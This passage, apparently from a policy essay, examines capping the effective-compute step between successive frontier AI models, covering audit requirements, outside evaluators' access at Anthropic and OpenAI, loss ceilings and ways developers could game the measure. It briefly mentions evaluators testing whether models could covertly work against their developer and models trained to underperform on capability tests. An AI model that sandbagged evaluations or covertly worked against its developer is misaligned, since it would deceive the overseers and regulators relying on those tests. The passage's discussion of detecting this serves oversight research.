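| Tracks cost | about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶ | an efficient developer gets there for less |

Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute is the better proxy for risk. But they consider it much harder to measure and want any first filter to use something regulators can measure easily and early.

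Unlike raw compute, a benchmark score is something a developer might adjust to escape a rule without giving up much ability. Effective compute shares this weakness because its efficiency multiplier comes from a loss or a benchmark score.

A threshold on raw compute spares small companies, but one on effective compute could catch them. A developer ten times as efficient as the reference would reach an effective compute of 10²⁶ for about $7 million, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff and experiments. A cap on effective compute would need a separate minimum size to exempt such developers.

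Heim and Koessler would also count only pretraining. They argue that scaling laws describe only pretraining, that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute, and that people fine-tune the same model too often to re-measure it each time. The argument about fine-tuning's small share of compute has weakened since 2024, as developers have expanded reinforcement learning. Frequent fine-tuning is still a problem, so anyone writing a cap that includes post-training would have to specify which versions of a model an auditor measures.

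### What an auditor would need

For the pretraining part of the step, the auditor needs two losses, the exponent and the floor. In practice that means:

- a frozen copy of the reference method, including its code, data and settings, and chips to run it at several sizes
- the losses and FLOP of the developer's own test runs
- test text that the developer has not trained on
- the probabilities that the old and new models give to that text, converted to loss per byte
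- a complete list of the developer's large training runs, including those for unreleased models

Post-training adds the two finished models and permission to test both with the same run-time budget.

Little of this exposes secret algorithms, because the developer's own staff can run the old recipe on its own chips while the auditor supplies the text and checks the logs. But the auditor must see enough code to confirm that the recipe is the same. Reference runs at a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the last model's compute would together use about 11% of that amount, and a developer that kept its earlier tests could skip some of these runs.

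OpenAI published the first figures of this kind in November 2026, in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The paper reports losses on OpenAI's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft then scored its own MAI-2 Base on the same code and got 0.819, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. This let the two companies compare models without exchanging algorithms. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, pointed out that Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and that its access to the test text was a special case. Anthropic had published no comparable figures.

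An auditor needs the floor and the exponent as well as the losses. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and he says nobody knows the floor for the text. If a model has a loss of 0.76, its successor has a loss of 0.70, and the exponent is 0.093, as in the academic experiments, then the step between them is 2.4 with a floor of zero, 7.1 with a floor of 0.4 and about 160 with a floor of 0.6. Under a cap of 4, OpenAI would need one new model to reach 0.70 in the first case, two in the second and four in the third. OpenAI's smaller runs would narrow this range a good deal, because the floor and the exponent together have to fit the losses from those runs.

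### What access outside evaluators have now

In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangements Anthropic made in October. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November.

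| Evaluator | Company | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | risks, incidents and safety practices | six people with company laptops, offices and internal tools; publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | a narrow review; needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | checkpoints and records from that run |
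| Apollo Research | OpenAI | whether models could covertly work against their developer | six people for four months; can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI | quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | what happens inside models during training | reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

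None of the evaluators has the job of measuring effective compute. Zvi concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, because the evaluators have no access to its internal chat and can talk only to certain staff. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree with him.

Accounts differ on whether METR can see the architecture of Anthropic's model. CNA reports that it is off limits, while UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic can only ask METR to remove architectural details from what it publishes. If CNA is right, METR could count chip-hours but could not check a FLOP calculation based on the model's design or confirm that a reference run used the old recipe.

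The evaluators' independence is also unsettled. The companies choose their evaluators, and Anthropic pays one of them, the consultancy Accenture, directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This conflict of interest would be more serious if the evaluator's estimate decided whether a model was legal.

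The closest thing to a test of such an audit is METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, which is separate from the embedded evaluators' work. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, compute and unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). For the overall pace, it gave a range of 1.3 to 3.

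*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already passed the threshold in its own policy, a doubled rate of progress. But even after eleven weeks of unusually deep access, METR's range runs from well below 2 to above it. METR was estimating a change of pace across several models, which is harder than measuring one step. Still, a regulator's range would also fall on both sides of the cap whenever a step came close to it.

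Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would risk giving out "a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A regulator could see such evidence in confidence, but rival companies would have to obey the cap on trust, even though one purpose of the cap is to reassure them.

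### Forecasting the step before training

Heim and Koessler value raw compute partly because a developer knows it in advance. A large run uses tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan it carefully, and a regulator can require strong security from the first day. But a regulator that approved a run beforehand would have to rely on smaller tests to judge the efficiency of a new recipe.

Suppose the cap is 4 and a developer plans to use 3 times the FLOP of its last model. In tests at a hundredth of the frontier scale, the new recipe is 1.2 times as efficient as the old one, so the forecast step is 3.6. If at full scale the advantage is larger by a factor of 1.2, as the measured slopes suggest for refinements to the Transformer, the actual step is 4.3. If the recipe is a new kind of design and the advantage grows by a factor of 6, as the curves imply for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers,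 the actual step is about 22.

An auditor can get some warning by asking for tests at several sizes, since an advantage that grows with size will probably keep growing. These tests give no warning about methods that only begin to help at large scale.

The auditor can also watch the loss while training is under way. Rearranging the step formula gives the lowest loss that the cap allows:

lowest allowed loss = E + (L1 − E) × cap^(−α)

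If the last model's reducible loss was 0.50 and α is 0.093, the new model's reducible loss could fall no lower than 0.47 under a cap of 2, 0.44 under a cap of 4 and 0.40 under a cap of 10. The developer would have to stop pretraining at that loss. Enforcing this limit doesn't require counting the new model's FLOP or forecasting its efficiency. Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity would work similarly, except that he would apply one limit to all developers.

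A loss ceiling has its own problems. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which makes the loss drop faster, so a model that looked safely within the cap could pass it in the last few days. A developer forced to stop would have paid for a larger model than it was allowed to finish, and would press the regulator to let it continue. The ceiling also doesn't limit capability gains from post-training, which comes after pre-training.

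Audits would have to be quick to keep up with training. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR's study, by comparison, took eleven weeks.

### Ways to game the measure

Companies usually want a new model to score as well as possible, but under a cap on the step, a developer benefits if its new model seems less capable than it is or its old one seems more capable.

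A developer that could choose its reference would choose the published curve that gave the smallest step. It could also shrink the measured gain by retuning its previous method with what it has learned since. The regulator should therefore choose the reference. If the reference is the developer's previous method, the developer should deposit the code, data and settings with the auditor when its last model is approved, and change nothing afterwards.

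A developer could also make the step look smaller by leaving text that resembles the test out of the new model's training data, or by giving the old model extra training on such text before the comparison. If the old model's reducible loss is 0.50, raising the new model's test loss by 0.036, about 1.5% of a total loss of 2.3, would make a true step of 10 look like 4. An auditor can make both methods harder by keeping the test secret, drawing it from many fields, replacing it for each audit and storing a sealed copy of the old model. Very recent text is a poor choice for the test, because the new model has trained on more text about recent events and the step would look too large.

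The easiest way around the cap is to move gains into post-training, and a company could do this without meaning to cheat. Zvi points out that on OpenAI's graph, pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison, but an auditor using that loss to enforce a cap would have measured almost no step, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously over that period. The auditor therefore also has to test the finished models' abilities, and repeat the tests when the developer adds more post-training.

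A developer could respond by training a model to underperform on those tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI systems to search the developer's research records for signs of such training.

A company gains little by renaming models if the rule compares each one with the best model in use six months earlier, but the auditor still has to know which models exist. Infobae reports that Anthropic's published estimate of its acceleration was 1.7 times, while METR's was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not released. To check for undeclared models, an auditor can compare the hours a company's chips were busy with the hours its declared runs should have taken. A cloud provider can supply the usage records for rented chips. For a company that owns its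 data centres, the auditor would need direct monitoring, such as the network taps that the AI Futures Project lists as the deepest form of access.

### From a trigger to a cap

Even if an auditor could measure compute accurately, it might be the wrong thing to measure. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute is a poor guide to risk and that the relationship between the two is changing quickly. For example, the open model Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. She attributes such results to better data and training methods, and adds that computation at run time can change how dangerous a model is without appearing in the training total. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold. She warns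 that rules that are vague about how to count FLOP will illustrate Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Effective compute partly answers Hooker's first complaint, because the multiplier is meant to count better data and methods, but it doesn't answer her complaint about prediction. Pachocki also says that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Hooker thinks this makes any fixed number arbitrary. Pachocki thinks that because nobody knows what a model at a loss of 0.70 will be able to do, developers should agree on a limit and stay below it until they can monitor such models. Hooker's objection is strongest against a threshold meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. A cap on the step depends on a weaker claim, that a small step is less likely than a large one to surprise people badly, though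 the size of the cap would still be somewhat arbitrary.

Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with a threshold set at a percentile of each year's models, and would replace compute alone with an index of several measures. The percentile threshold could identify the leading models every year, but it would rise as fast as they did, so it couldn't slow their growth. The index is more useful for a cap because it would capture gains that training compute misses.

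The usual defence of compute thresholds, made in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), is that they are an easy, if imperfect, way to select models for a closer look. Heim and Koessler compare them to the screening levels of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. If the first check flags a harmless site, the agency carries out an unnecessary assessment.

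That defence does not cover a cap that forbids a model outright. Heim and Koessler would attach lighter requirements to cruder measures and keep the heavy, final ones for measures that track risk more closely. By that standard, effective compute could justify somewhat heavier requirements than raw FLOP can, if an auditor could measure it as reliably. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions based on compute alone, as long as the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

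A cap could work as a precaution. A developer whose model exceeded it would have to stop training and keep the model out of use, including for its own research, until outside evaluators had tested it. If the existing safeguards could handle whatever the evaluators found, the developer could carry on. This resembles Anthropic's old fourfold trigger, except that people outside the company would decide when training could resume.
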